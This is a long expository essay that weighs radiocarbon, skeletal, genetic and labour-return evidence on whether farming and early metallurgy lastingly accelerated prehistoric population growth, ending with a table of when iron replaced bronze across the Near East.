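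Cemetery evidence, which the next section examines, has led some researchers to estimate that farming raised fertility by about two births per woman. If deaths had stayed the same, an increase from 4.11 to 6.11 births would have made the population grow by about 1.6% a year and double every 43 years. No region could have kept this up for long. If farmers did have that many more children, more of those children must have died young, and deaths must have risen to almost match births.

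Tallavaara and Jørgensen doubt that a long-term average growth rate can show how many children women had. Recorded hunter-gatherer populations often grow by 1% to 3% a year, and 100 people growing at that rate would become billions in under 2,000 years. Real populations must therefore have repeatedly grown quickly and then crashed. Tax records of the Sámi, who lived by hunting and fishing in northern Scandinavia, show such swings in the 16th and 17th centuries. Some of the declines followed war or a shortage of game.

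The objection is good if we read 4.11 as the number of births a forager woman normally had. Births and deaths may rarely have been close to balance in any one generation, but they must have nearly balanced over 7,000 years, or the population would have exploded or vanished. The long-term average growth rate is also the relevant one for deciding whether farming caused a lasting acceleration.

### Were these really foragers against farmers?

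The comparison with Europe is weaker than it looks because the European growth rate covers foragers as well as farmers. Stephen Shennan, an archaeologist at University College London, and colleagues estimated that rate in 2013 by fitting a single growth curve to 13,658 dates from western Europe. The curve runs from 10,000 to 4,000 years ago. Farming reached central Europe about 7,500 years ago, but didn't reach Britain, Ireland and southern Scandinavia until about 6,000 years ago, so foragers were the only inhabitants of Britain for two thirds of the period.

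Zahid and colleagues therefore compared American foragers with a mixture of European foragers and farmers. A single growth rate fitted to that mixture can't show whether the farming populations grew faster. Richerson and colleagues cite the result as evidence about early farmers in the Fertile Crescent, but the comparison included no dates from there.

Zahid and colleagues corrected their own data for lost material, but the published European curve was uncorrected, so it combined population growth with the better survival of younger remains. Applying the same correction in Europe would lower growth there by about 0.016 percentage points a year. Without it, the curve if anything overstates European growth.

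Migration affects the growth rates of both farmers and foragers. Newcomers brought farming to much of Europe, so some of the population growth there came from people moving in. In Wyoming and Colorado, people were still filling a recently settled continent 13,000 years ago. Growth into empty land is weak evidence of how fast foragers were innovating.

The check against world population is weaker still. The published estimates come at intervals of 1,000 years, with a stated error of 100%. Zahid and colleagues correctly call the check completely independent of their method, but Tallavaara and Jørgensen warn that the prehistoric parts of such population reconstructions usually rest on assumption rather than data. Also, the average growth rate from 12,000 to 2,000 years ago could be the same whether the rate was steady or rose halfway through.

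Treating 0.04% as a natural human rate raises another problem. Zahid and colleagues calculate that at this rate, counting back from a billion people in 1800, only a few people would have been alive 50,000 years ago. The real number was larger, so average growth before the Holocene must have been slower. If foragers and farmers did share a rate of 0.04% afterwards, growth had already accelerated before farming could have affected it, and the warmer, steadier climate would be an obvious possible cause.

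### Booms and collapses in Europe

Shennan and colleagues were mainly interested in fluctuations around the long-term trend. They divided 7,944 of their dates among 12 regions of western Europe and simulated 50,000 records for each region, assuming steady growth. Then they looked for periods when the real record rose or fell further than the simulated ones.

In 10 of the 12 regions, population rose significantly when farming arrived and later dropped back to the trend. In Scotland and Ireland it fell well below the trend. Some declines were roughly 30% to 60%, comparable to estimates for the Black Death. The pattern appeared in central Europe about 7,500 years ago and again in the north-west about 1,500 years later, so a single continent-wide disaster can't explain it.

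They found no convincing link with any of seven climate records. They suggest that farmers may have exhausted their soils, suffered from disease or depended on too few crops, but call these explanations speculative. Migration could also explain some declines, though not easily in Ireland, Scotland and southern England, where populations rose and fell at roughly the same time.

Heaton and colleagues consider this kind of simulation test unreliable because it still compares one summed curve with others. The case for the booms is stronger where different kinds of evidence agree. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014) used the ages of people buried in cemeteries and found evidence of a similar rise after farming began, but the cemetery data were too uncertain to confirm the collapse that followed.

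Pollen provides an independent check on later declines. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) reports that forest grew back there between 2900 and 2500 BC, with similar regrowth in southern Sweden and Denmark around 3100–2800 BC. Archaeologists' choice of samples can't easily explain trees returning to fields and pastures. But these episodes came long after farming first reached central Europe, so they are stronger evidence that population collapses happened than for the timing of the first one.

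*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) finds that population in the central Mediterranean rose markedly when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and peaked about 600 years later. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) finds two booms in Europe between 8,200 and 7,200 years ago, with a pause between them. Coarser studies had treated this period as one long phase of growth. The 2024 paper puts most regional growth rates below 0.5% a year. That is up to 12 times the long-term rate, but two centuries of growth at 0.5% multiplies a population by only about 2.7.

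A boom that falls back to the old trend leaves no lasting rise in the population level, let alone in its growth rate. But Shennan and colleagues fitted their trend to the centuries before and after farming together. If farming had raised the long-term growth rate a little, the fitted trend would include part of that increase, and a population back on trend would still be growing faster than the foragers had.

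### Did growth speed up as populations grew?

Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* that prehistoric populations repeatedly grew faster as they became larger, much as European populations did during the Industrial Revolution. In their account, more people produced more innovations, which made it possible to feed more people.

They used a global database of radiocarbon dates and chose the eight of 17 world regions that seemed least affected by uneven research. In each region they looked for the one date that best divided the summed record into two parts. The table converts their dates to BC.

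| Region | Population begins to rise | Estimated break |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | about 10,000 BC | 8490 BC |
| Europe | about 6250 BC | 4440 BC |
| East Asia | about 6050 BC | 3750 BC |
| South America | about 5250–4850 BC | 2550 BC |
| West Africa | about 4650 BC | 1950 BC |
| North America | about 3150 BC | 750 BC |
| Southern Africa | about 2550 BC | 650 BC |
| Australia | about 2350 BC | 350 BC |

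A break of this kind can appear even when the growth rate is constant. Lima and colleagues searched for breaks in the height of the curve, not in its logarithm, and steady percentage growth always bends upwards on such a graph, so two lines fit it better than one. For example, a population growing at a constant 0.04% a year for 14,000 years would show a "break" roughly 2,700 to 3,700 years before the end of the record, depending on whether the fitted lines are flat or sloping. The late breaks in North America, southern Africa and Australia could have arisen in much this way. The breaks in the Middle East, Europe and East Asia came too early for that, so something more than steady growth probably happened there.

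Lima and colleagues also do not describe a correction for lost material. Such losses make recent growth look faster, which would tend to exaggerate the contrast between the earlier and later parts of each record.

Next they looked at individual waves of growth and fitted an equation to them:

R = Rₘ − c × x − w ÷ x

R is the growth rate per 30-year generation, x is the population size, and Rₘ is the highest growth rate in ideal conditions. The term c × x represents competition, which slows growth more as the population gets larger. The term w ÷ x represents the disadvantage of having too few people to cooperate, which shrinks as the population gets larger. As the population grows, the growth rate therefore rises until x equals √(w ÷ c) and then falls.

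The waves lasted 365 years on average, and the equation fitted nearly all of them, among foragers as well as farmers. Lima and colleagues take this fit as evidence that cooperation and innovation drove each wave, and that neither the adoption of farming nor the Industrial Revolution was unique.

This result is much less surprising because they fitted the equation only to uninterrupted periods of growth. Each period begins just after a low point and ends just before a high point. The growth rate is close to zero at both ends, so it must rise and then fall in between. Any smooth wave would give the same hump, even if the population had only swung up and down with the rainfall.

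Lima and colleagues also averaged each record over 200 years before fitting the equation, which makes the result less reliable because a moving average can turn random scatter into waves. An average wave lasts 365 years, or about 12 generations, so the equation's three adjustable numbers are fitted to only about a dozen data points. They don't report a fairer test, which would put simulated dates from a steadily growing population through the same steps and count how often the hump appeared.

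So their result is compatible with cooperation speeding up growth, but is poor evidence for it. Even if they are right about the mechanism, each burst of faster growth ended within a few centuries.

### Metals in the population record

Lima and colleagues mention metallurgy as one of several innovations that accompanied population growth in farming societies, but they didn't test any break against the arrival of copper or iron. The Middle Eastern break came roughly 3,000 years before copper smelting, and Australia had a break without farming or metal. The European break, at 4440 BC, came while copper was becoming common in the Balkans. It also came after farming reached central Europe but before it reached Britain and Scandinavia, so a single date for the whole continent can't separate the effects of farming and copper.

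No break in the Middle East, Europe or East Asia coincides with the spread of iron. This isn't evidence against an effect of iron, because the procedure allowed only one break per region. Once it had placed a break in the fifth millennium BC, it could not place another in the first.

*Tracing long-term demographic changes* (2019) adds a little evidence on copper from broader estimates of population density, though it doesn't isolate copper's effect. In southeastern Europe, densities after the introduction of farming and copper were already comparable to those around 1500 BC. That looks more like a rise to a new level than a lasting increase in the growth rate. Farther north, the main increase came in the late fourth and early third millennia BC, and the study associates it with wheels, wagons and better ploughing.

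### A staircase that looks like a slope

If populations grew in waves, the steady growth that Zahid and colleagues found may be an average over many separate steps. Freeman, Hard and colleagues proposed this in 2021 for foragers in central and coastal Texas, whose summed records also seem to grow exponentially. In their model, when a population nears the limit of its food supply, people change what they eat or how they organise themselves, which raises the limit. In central Texas, for instance, foragers increasingly used large earth ovens, which let them cook wild bulbs in bulk.

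Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *A model of long-term population growth*, developed the idea further and applied it to central western Argentina, where some people adopted farming during the last 3,000 years. The basic equation for growth per person is

f = r − S × p ÷ K

where p is the population, r its maximum growth rate, S the cost of living together in larger groups, and K the productivity of the resources that people use. Growth stops at p = r × K ÷ S. K has the role that technology and land have in the Malthusian model, so doubling it once has only a level effect.

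Growth over thousands of years therefore requires K to keep rising or S to keep falling. In the model, people innovate when f drops below what they can tolerate, and the innovation starts a new wave. A better climate can also start one.

Freeman, Gil and colleagues compared radiocarbon dates from Argentina with climate records and chemical traces of diet in human bones. In their evaluation, which they call preliminary, population expanded more consistently when diets changed. This fits the idea that new ways of producing food drove growth. They also ask whether the adoption of farming was a revolutionary event or one example of a more general process, but evidence from one region isn't enough to decide.

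Newer methods are designed to measure foragers and farmers separately. In *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025), Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues fitted a model of two competing populations to dates from Denmark, eastern Iberia and the Japanese island of Kyushu. The model includes migration, foragers who take up farming, and extra deaths or departures caused by contact between the groups. In all three places, the best estimate is that there was initially about one farmer for every seven foragers.

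This is a clear improvement on labelling a whole region "farming". But each population in the model grows towards a fixed maximum, so the model describes how farmers replaced foragers over a few centuries. It cannot represent growth that stays faster for thousands of years.

### Reading a boom and an acceleration from the same data

A single summed record could contain both a regional boom and a lasting acceleration, because they appear at different timescales. A boom is a bulge lasting a few centuries, while an acceleration is a small increase in slope that persists beneath many such bulges. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* (2023) describes repeated regional booms and busts on top of a generally rising population. The rising trend alone does not show an acceleration, because its slope could be the same as before farming.

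Even a doubling of the long-term growth rate would be hard to detect in radiocarbon dates. If farming raised the rate from 0.02% to 0.04% a year, the population after 2,000 years would be about 1.5 times as large as it would have been at the old rate. In Wyoming and Colorado, ordinary swings often moved the population almost that far from its trend. After 4,000 years the factor would be 2.2, which is easier to see, but over that long a period the correction for lost material matters nearly as much as the acceleration. Younger material survives better, which looks like population growth, and this false growth rate rises by about 0.016 percentage points between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago. The acceleration that the researcher is trying to detect is 0.02 points.

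The radiocarbon record is good evidence against a lasting tenfold acceleration in population growth when farming arrived in Europe, though it can't rule out a doubling. If farming had raised growth to 0.4% a year and kept it there for 2,000 years, the population would have multiplied about 3,000 times. The European dates show no such increase, and no plausible sampling bias could hide one.

To look for a smaller change, researchers would need to compare growth in one region for several thousand years before and after farming arrived, correcting for lost material in the same way throughout. They would also need to check whether a curve with a bend fits better than one without, after allowing for booms and migration. None of the studies by Zahid, Shennan and Lima and their colleagues ran this test. It would be even harder for copper and iron, because both spread among people who were already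 farming and whose populations were already rising and falling for other reasons.

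## Skeletons, genes and the yield of early farms

Cemeteries and DNA provide evidence of past population growth that doesn't depend on how many samples archaeologists chose to date. Cemeteries show the ages at which people died, and the DNA of living people holds traces of how many ancestors they had at different times. Neither is precise enough to check the growth rate of 0.04% a year found in the radiocarbon record, but both bear on whether farming raised births and population. Studies of early farmers' work and health help to explain how it could have.

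### Young skeletons as a sign of many births

Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel, a French anthropologist, looked for farming's effect on births in the ages of the dead. In 2002 he proposed this ratio:

P = deaths at ages 5 to 19 ÷ all deaths at age 5 and over

The ratio leaves out children under five because their small bones decay faster, excavators miss them, and many communities treated their bodies differently. Galeta and Pankowská (2023), in *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios*, explain that the cutoffs at ages 5 and 20 also suit the evidence. Teeth and growing bones show fairly reliably whether a person died before or after each age, whereas age estimates for adult skeletons often span decades.

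A high ratio can come from a high birth rate as well as from dangerous childhoods. Suppose that in a population of constant size, 20% of the people who die aged 5 or over are under 20, and that these young people die at 12 on average and the adults at 45. Now suppose the population has long been growing at 1% a year, with the same risk of death at every age. The adults who die this year were born, on average, 33 years before the young people who die this year, when there were only 72% as many births. This means fewer adult deaths for each young death, so P rises from 20% to about 26%. With growth of 2% a year, P is about a third.

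Bocquet-Appel found such a rise when he compared 68 groups of skeletons from the last foragers and first farmers, nearly all of them in Europe. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020) reports that his evidence grew to about 200 cemeteries. In the Levant, the lands along the eastern Mediterranean, estimated fertility rose from about 4.5 births per woman to about 10. Researchers call this rise in births, and the population growth they think followed, the Neolithic demographic transition.

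### Why births don't give a growth rate

Fertility in the Levant could not have stayed that high for long unless most of the extra children died before having children of their own. The ratio can't show how many died, partly because it excludes the youngest children.

Converting the ratio into a growth rate requires assuming a level of mortality, and Galeta and Pankowská show how much the result depends on that assumption. They use a closely related ratio, deaths at age 5 and over divided by deaths at age 20 and over, and calculate the growth rate that a value of 1.2 would imply under three mortality assumptions.

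| Life expectancy at birth in the comparison populations | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|
| 18–25 years | −0.8% |
| 18–38 years | −0.1% |
| 42–74 years | +1.9% |

The same skeletons could thus come from a population that was shrinking or one that was growing fast. Bocquet-Appel used life expectancies from 18 to 38 years, but Neolithic life expectancy probably didn't exceed 25, so his growth rates are likely too high.

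Small cemeteries add a large random error to growth estimates. Of Bocquet-Appel's 68 groups, 72% had fewer than 100 skeletons. If 10% of all deaths occur between ages 5 and 19, that age group's share of a sample of 100 skeletons can range from 4% to 19% by chance. Galeta and Pankowská simulated cemeteries of different sizes and found that estimated growth is uncertain by 1.4 percentage points either way with 50 adult skeletons, and still by 0.7 points with 500.

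They then recalculated growth for 63 of Bocquet-Appel's groups. Their figures averaged 0.61 points a year lower, but the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.98, so groups that had looked fast-growing still did. The critique therefore casts more doubt on the growth rates themselves than on the contrast between foragers and farmers.

Both calculations use the same range of mortality before and after farming, which Galeta and Pankowská call unrealistic. This weakens the contrast, because if diseases of village life killed more older children and teenagers, P would have risen even without extra births.

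Pooling cemeteries reduces the random error, but not enough to measure long-term growth. Averaging 60 cemeteries of 50 adults each would reduce it to about 0.18 percentage points if their errors were independent, which is still more than four times the long-term growth rate of 0.04%. Cemeteries are reasonable evidence that births rose with farming, but we can't tell from them whether growth over thousands of years doubled or stayed the same.

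### From a family tree to a population size

DNA covers a much longer period. People inherit mitochondrial DNA, a small piece separate from the chromosomes, only from their mothers. The maternal lines of any group of people therefore form a single family tree. Going back in time, two lines merge at a shared ancestor, and geneticists call this merging coalescence.

Lines merge sooner in a small population because two people are more likely to have the same mother. If N women have children in each generation, and k separate lines remain, the expected number of generations until the next merger is

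waiting time = N ÷ [k × (k − 1) ÷ 2]

The expression in square brackets is the number of pairs that could merge. Ten lines make 45 pairs, so if the wait is 100 generations, N is about 4,500. Geneticists estimate the waiting times from the tree and use them to calculate N for successive periods. In a population that has expanded, few lines merge in recent generations, so the outer branches are long. Many mutations therefore appear in only one person in the sample, which *An earlier revolution* describes as the expected sign of growth.

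N is the "effective" population size, the size of an idealised, freely mixing population that would produce the same tree. It is usually well below the actual number of people, and it can change when groups merge or become isolated, even if the number of people stays the same. The tree measures time in mutations, so geneticists need a mutation rate to convert it to years. If the true rate is twice the assumed one, every date on the tree is twice as old as it should be.

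### Did growth begin before farming?

In 2011 Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain reported that populations had grown faster after farming began. They separated mitochondrial lineages associated with farmers from those associated with foragers and reconstructed their histories. They found expansions within the last 10,000 years in Europe, southeastern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, starting at about the same time as farming. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* cites their estimate of a fivefold increase in population growth.

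Other geneticists date the main expansions earlier. *Major Population Expansion of East Asians Began before Neolithic Time* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2011) used mitochondrial genomes from randomly sampled people instead of selecting lineages linked to farming. In 2012 the same group analysed more than 900 genomes from several continents and placed the start of the major expansions around 15,000–11,000 years ago in Africa, 13,000 in Europe and 12,000–8,000 in the Americas.

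*Human Genetic Data Reveal Contrasting Demographic Patterns between Sedentary and Nomadic Populations* (Aimé, Laval and colleagues, 2013) found even earlier dates for population growth. The study covered 66 populations in Africa and Eurasia, using mitochondrial DNA from 2,429 people and 20 stretches of non-sex chromosomes from 404. The table gives the most recent dates it estimated, which assume a fast mutation rate. The slower rate it also tried puts the growth twice as long ago.

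| Population today | Type of DNA | Growth began at least | Farming began in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African farmers | Mitochondrial | 31,000–45,000 years ago | 5,000–4,000 years ago |
| Han Chinese | Chromosomal | 36,000 years ago | 9,000 years ago |
| Central Asian farmers | Mitochondrial | 14,000 years ago (average) | 8,000 years ago |

Aimé and colleagues could date the Eurasian mitochondrial expansions to the Neolithic only by assuming a mutation rate at least twice their fast rate, which they consider unrealistic. Even at that rate, the African expansions would have begun before farming. The team found no growth among African foragers, and suggests that populations that were already growing may have been more likely to take up farming.

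Some of their results should make us cautious. Chromosomal DNA indicated that the ancestors of the Danes and Japanese had declined in number, while mitochondrial DNA from the same populations indicated growth. *Autosomal Resequence Data Reveal Late Stone Age Signals of Population Expansion* (Cox, Morales and colleagues, 2009) found expansions among African foragers as well as farmers.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Aimé and colleagues dated the start of growth, whereas Gignoux, Henn and Mountain compared how fast populations grew. An early start is not evidence against a later acceleration, since a population can start growing 40,000 years ago and speed up 8,000 years ago. John Hawks, in *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions*, proposes such a history for Africa, with one phase of growth before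 30,000 years ago and another after people took up farming.

The choice of lineages matters too. Fu, Rudan and colleagues (2012), in *Complete Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal Neolithic Expansion into Europe*, used DNA from ancient skeletons to identify lineages typical of early farmers and of foragers, then looked at these lineages in 1,151 living Europeans. This makes it easier to see what happened to the farmers, but farming lineages could have boomed without any growth in the total population if farmers had replaced foragers one for one.

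A better mutation rate hasn't settled the matter. In *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, Miller, Manica and Amos (2018) used a rate calibrated with ancient DNA to analyse more than 1,700 people from 20 populations. They found no changes in population size that matched the arrival of farming, and most of the changes they did find were much older. Since archaeological evidence for Neolithic population growth is strong, the most likely explanation is that their method missed it. They also warn that the older changes may reflect how populations were divided and mixed rather than changes in their size.

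The fivefold increase is compatible with the radiocarbon record, since growth before the Holocene must have been slower than 0.04% a year, and a rise from 0.008% to 0.04% would be fivefold. But the warmer climate could have caused such a rise instead of farming.

### An hour of farming against an hour of foraging

A common explanation for the spread of farming is that it gave people more food per hour of work than foraging did. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, tested this by estimating the calories people obtained from an hour of each. No records exist of the first farmers' work, so he relied mainly on data from recent foragers and from recent farmers who used hand tools and had plenty of land.

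Farmers also have to process grain, store it and save some for seed. Before any adjustment for risk or delay, Bowles's calculation for cereals is

calories per hour = (K × f × c) ÷ [H × (p + s)]

K is the harvest in kilograms, f the fraction that people can eat, c the calories per kilogram and H the hours of work in the fields. p is the time spent dehusking and grinding for each hour in the fields. The factor s, which is greater than 1, accounts for the extra fieldwork needed to make up for seed and storage losses.

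Suppose a farmer harvests one kilogram of grain per hour of fieldwork, 75% of it edible, and the grain contains 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram. The return is 2,550 kilocalories per hour of fieldwork. But if p is 1 and s is 1.25, the food takes 2.25 hours of work in total, and the return falls to about 1,130 kilocalories per hour.

Bowles found that cereal farming returned an average of 1,041 kilocalories per hour and foraging 1,662, so farming returned 63% as much. Farmers also wait months for their food and depend on a few crops that can fail together. When he adjusted for both disadvantages, the figure fell to 58%.

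Most of the remaining biases favour farming. Recent farmers have metal tools and better crops than the first farmers had. About 46% of a harvest of wild einkorn, an early wheat, is edible, compared with 76% for modern domesticated einkorn. Recent foragers often live on poor land because farmers took the best land. But the first farmers probably had more land per worker than recent farmers. To allow for this, Bowles raised all the farming returns by about 8%, based on how much extra land increased millet harvests in the Gambia.

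His forager data were few and varied widely. A test that ranks the returns found a clear difference between farming and foraging (p < 0.005), but a test of the averages was less conclusive (p < 0.078). There is good evidence that early cereal farming was not much more productive per hour than foraging, but weaker evidence that it was 37% less productive.

Even so, a forager could have gained from a little farming. Foragers who plant a small field can give up their least rewarding wild food, which may take more work per calorie than the crop. *Spread of the cycles* describes how returns to foraging fall as more people hunt and gather in the same area, while returns to farming stay fairly steady as long as there is spare land. Farming therefore becomes worthwhile above some population density, and people may go back to foraging if density falls.

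This doesn't explain why people later came to depend on farming. Once they had given up the poor wild foods, relying more on farming meant giving up the best ones too. Bowles therefore thinks the wider spread of farming had more to do with births and military strength than with easier work.

### More births and more deaths among the Agta

The Agta of the northern Philippines let researchers examine that trade-off among living people. Some move between temporary camps and live mostly by fishing, hunting and gathering, while others have settled and grow more of their food. In *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016) tested the blood of 345 Agta and compared their health, births and child deaths.

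People who were more settled had more viral and worm infections, and more of their children died. But settled women also had so many more births that they still had more surviving children. Women who took part in farming also had more surviving children. Page and colleagues conclude that farming could have spread for this reason, even though each child was less likely to survive.

*Demography of grandmothering* gives fertility rates of 7.7 births per woman for settled Agta and 6.6 for mobile Agta. If child survival had been equal, the difference would add about 0.6 percentage points to yearly population growth. Higher child mortality among the settled Agta offset part of that gain. For example, if 65% of mobile women's children survived to 15, a survival rate of 56% among settled women's children would cancel the whole advantage.

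The Agta are not a sample of Neolithic villagers. They also trade and work for wages, and families who settle may differ in other ways from those who keep moving. No early farming population could have kept even a 0.6-point advantage for long, so the study is better evidence for how a boom could start than for a lasting acceleration.

Settled life didn't mean less work either. Mark Dyble and colleagues estimate that Agta who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week, compared with 20 for foragers, according to the University of Cambridge. Women in the communities that farmed most had half as much leisure time as women in communities that only foraged.

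The extra work of farming should, if anything, have reduced fertility. *Impact of energy availability and physical activity on variation in fertility* explains that heavy work combined with too little food can delay pregnancy, while women who gain weight as they breastfeed start ovulating again sooner. Something else about farming must have outweighed the effect of the extra work. Aimé and colleagues suggest that the carbohydrates in cereals may help women recover faster after giving birth. They also note that nomadic women usually have at least four years between births. Mothers who move less don't have to carry small children as far.

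### Smaller bodies in the central Mediterranean

Skeletons can show both when people died and how well they grew. The central Mediterranean study compares the region's radiocarbon record with height estimates for 361 people and body mass estimates for 334, spread over 30,000 years. Height had been falling slowly since the ice age, fell faster from about 9,000 years ago and was lowest around 6,500 years ago. Farming arrived about 8,100 years ago, so it may have contributed to the decline but can't have started it.

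The study suggests that early farmers' bodies used energy to fight disease or have children that would otherwise have gone into growth. The newcomers who brought farming to the region had different genes, which could explain some of the change. But elsewhere in prehistoric Europe, people's skeletons don't always match the heights predicted from their genes, so living conditions probably mattered too. Chemical traces in the bones of 1,986 people show no marked change in diet when farming arrived. People were already eating mainly food from the land, although these traces can't show whether they had enough of it.

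Overcrowding alone explains the timing poorly. The radiocarbon record there peaks about 7,500 years ago and then declines until about 6,450 years ago, so people were shortest near the low point of the population, when they should have had more land each. The height curve is too heavily smoothed to date the minimum exactly, but it does not support the idea that body size rose and fell with the amount of land per person.

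### More people without easier work

Bowles measured food per hour of work, but population density depends on food per square kilometre, so farming could support a denser population even with a lower hourly return. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* expresses the land a group needs as its population times the area needed to feed one person. If farming makes each square kilometre yield ten times as much food, ten times as many people can live there. At 63% of the foragers' return per hour, each person would have to work about 1.6 times as long for the same calories.

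Such a group can spread without persuading its neighbours that farming is a better life. It has more surviving children, needs more land as its numbers grow and can outnumber foragers in a fight. Bowles adds that farmers had stored grain and herds to protect, so they had a reason to invest in weapons, which they could also use to take land.

Population can also rise without better technology if raising children takes fewer resources. In the Malthusian model, with α at one third as before, a 37% fall in the resources needed to raise a child eventually lowers income per worker by 37% and quadruples the population. An economist who assumed that these needs had stayed the same would mistake that growth for technological progress. The quadrupling happens only once, so a fall in the resources needed per child could have caused a large Neolithic population boom without a lasting acceleration in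 growth.

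## How much metal was made, and what it changed

Farming let more people live on the same land, even if they had to work harder for their food. Metal could raise output only indirectly, by letting people clear, dig and harvest faster or farm land they couldn't work with stone and wood. Or it may only have given them new things to wear, bury and fight with. To tell these effects apart, we need to know what people made from each metal, how much of it they had, and whether it worked better than the material it replaced.

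### What each metal can do

Copper melts at 1,085 °C. A charcoal fire with a good supply of air can reach that temperature, so smiths could pour copper into a mould and make many axes of the same shape. But pure copper is soft. Hammering hardens it and also makes it brittle, so smiths had to anneal it repeatedly, heating it to soften it again. Usable ore also occurs in relatively few places.

Tin makes copper much harder. Bronze with about 10% tin also melts at a lower temperature than copper, about 950 °C according to OER Project's *The Iron Age*. But tin is scarcer than copper, and some of the tin in eastern Mediterranean bronze may have come from as far away as Central Asia.

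Iron is far more abundant than copper: the Earth's crust contains about 54,000 parts per million of iron and only 50 of copper. Ancient smelters couldn't use most of that iron, but workable iron deposits are still much more common than those of copper or tin.

Iron melts at 1,538 °C, and OER Project treats this as the temperature that an iron furnace had to withstand. Early smelters in the Near East actually worked well below it. In their furnaces, called bloomeries, burning charcoal gave off carbon monoxide, which pulled the oxygen out of the ore while the iron stayed solid:

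Fe₂O₃ + 3 CO → 2 Fe + 3 CO₂

Much of the remaining rock melted into slag. The iron formed a bloom, a spongy lump with slag in its pores. A smith had to reheat and hammer the bloom to squeeze the slag out. Because the iron never melted, smiths couldn't cast it and had to forge each tool separately.

All this work did not guarantee a better tool. Plain iron is not much harder than a 10% tin bronze, especially if the bronzesmith has hammered the edge cold. Iron is clearly better than bronze only when it contains some carbon, which makes it steel, and the smith has quenched it (cooled it rapidly from a high heat). Iron can absorb carbon from hot charcoal, a process called carburisation, but it can lose that carbon during long forging.

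### Axes and gold in the Balkans

By the later fifth millennium BC, people in the Balkans had gone from making copper beads to casting heavy axes and chisels. A widely cited estimate puts the surviving copper objects from that millennium at about 4.7 tonnes. Spread over 800 years, this is about 6 kg a year for a region with hundreds of villages. Actual output was certainly higher, because people melted down old tools and archaeologists have found only some of the rest. But even 50 times as much would be about 300 kg a year, enough for 600 half-kilogram axes.

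People buried some of the metal with their dead at Varna, on Bulgaria's Black Sea coast, around 4600–4300 BC. Excavators found about 3,000 gold objects there, weighing some 6 kg, along with copper axes and chisels. A handful of the roughly 300 graves held most of the gold, and one man was buried with nearly a thousand pieces.

Varna is good evidence of inequality and of a society rich enough to support skilled metalworkers, but poor evidence about productivity, because the axes buried there were no longer in use. Axes used to clear forest probably wore down and were melted down for reuse, so archaeologists are less likely to find them. The boom had ended by about 4000 BC, when people had abandoned many of the region's large settlements and far fewer heavy copper tools were in circulation.

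### Foragers with copper tools

The Old Copper tradition around Lake Superior is a better test of the effect of copper alone, because the foragers there had plenty of native copper and made metal tools without farming or smelting. The Balkan smelters were already farmers.

The people of North America's Old Copper Complex mined copper on a considerable scale. Some of their pits go more than 20 metres into bedrock, according to Eos, but archaeologists had no direct way to date the digging. *On the Timing of the Old Copper Complex in North America* (Pompeani, Steinman and colleagues, 2021) compared 53 radiocarbon dates from different settings with six lake-sediment records of mining and copper working. Dates from cremated remains, and from wood and cord still attached to copper objects, matched periods of high lead in the sediments. Dates from the mines were younger, probably because the dated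 material fell in after the miners had left.

Excluding three oddly young samples, the organic material attached to 15 copper objects dates to between about 6550 and 1630 BC. Archaeology Magazine's *Native American Copper Use in North America Re-Dated* puts the start of copper use at least 9,500 years ago, but the oldest of these samples is about a thousand years younger than that.

The University of Pittsburgh's *Oldest Record of Human-Caused Lead Pollution Detected* reports that sediment from three lakes near the pits contains lead pollution starting about 8,000 years ago. Scientific American puts the peak at around 6,000 years ago, which roughly indicates when mining was heaviest. Foragers therefore used copper tools for about five millennia, ample time for a lasting rise in the growth rate to become visible.

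The foragers built no towns, and archaeologists have not tied any lasting surge in population to copper. In the continental radiocarbon record that Lima and colleagues used, North America's population began to rise only around 3150 BC, nearly a thousand years after the peak in lead, but a continental average could easily hide growth around one lake. Stewart (2024), in *Copper Metallurgists of 8,000 Years Ago*, points out that archaeologists know of few settlements from this period and have properly excavated even fewer. Most of the information comes from a handful of cemeteries. This evidence makes dramatic growth unlikely, but archaeologists could have missed a modest increase.

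By about 1000 BC, people had stopped using most kinds of copper tools, and later they made copper mainly into ornaments. Many archaeologists have attributed the change to growing populations and more complex societies, in which copper became a sign of rank. The archaeologist Michelle Bebber tested a simpler explanation, that the tools weren't very good.

*A Comparative Functional Analysis of Old Copper Culture Utilitarian Implements* (Bebber, 2019) describes three experiments with replicas. One compared copper and stone spear points in a ballistics test, and another compared copper and stone knives for cutting and durability. The third used a materials-testing machine to compare how well copper and bone awls punched holes.

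The copper points and knives performed worse than the stone ones. Bebber, Norris and colleagues note in *Controlled experiments support the role of function* (2019) that the awl was the copper tool that stayed in use, and Archaeology Magazine reports that Bebber found copper awls more effective than bone ones. People therefore seem to have kept only the copper tools that worked better than the alternatives. Social rank may still explain why they then made the metal into ornaments.

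These results undermine the assumption that a tool raises output just because it is metal. We can't tell from them what copper did elsewhere, because a cast Balkan axe is a different tool from a hammered spear point, and none of the three experiments involved felling trees.

### How iron replaced bronze

Iron became common at different times across the Near East, and the dates below are approximate because archaeologists have studied some regions much more closely than others.

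| Region | When iron became more common |
|---|---|
| Cyprus and the Levant | More finds from the 12th–11th centuries BC; main growth in the southern Levant in the 10th–9th |
| Central Anatolia | Extensive use by the 9th century BC |
| Northwestern Iran | 11th–9th centuries BC |
| Assyria | Growing quantities in lists of booty from the 9th century BC; iron had replaced bronze for many objects by the 8th–7th |
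| Eastern Black Sea coast | 8th–6th centuries BC |
| Egypt | Probably the 7th century BC |

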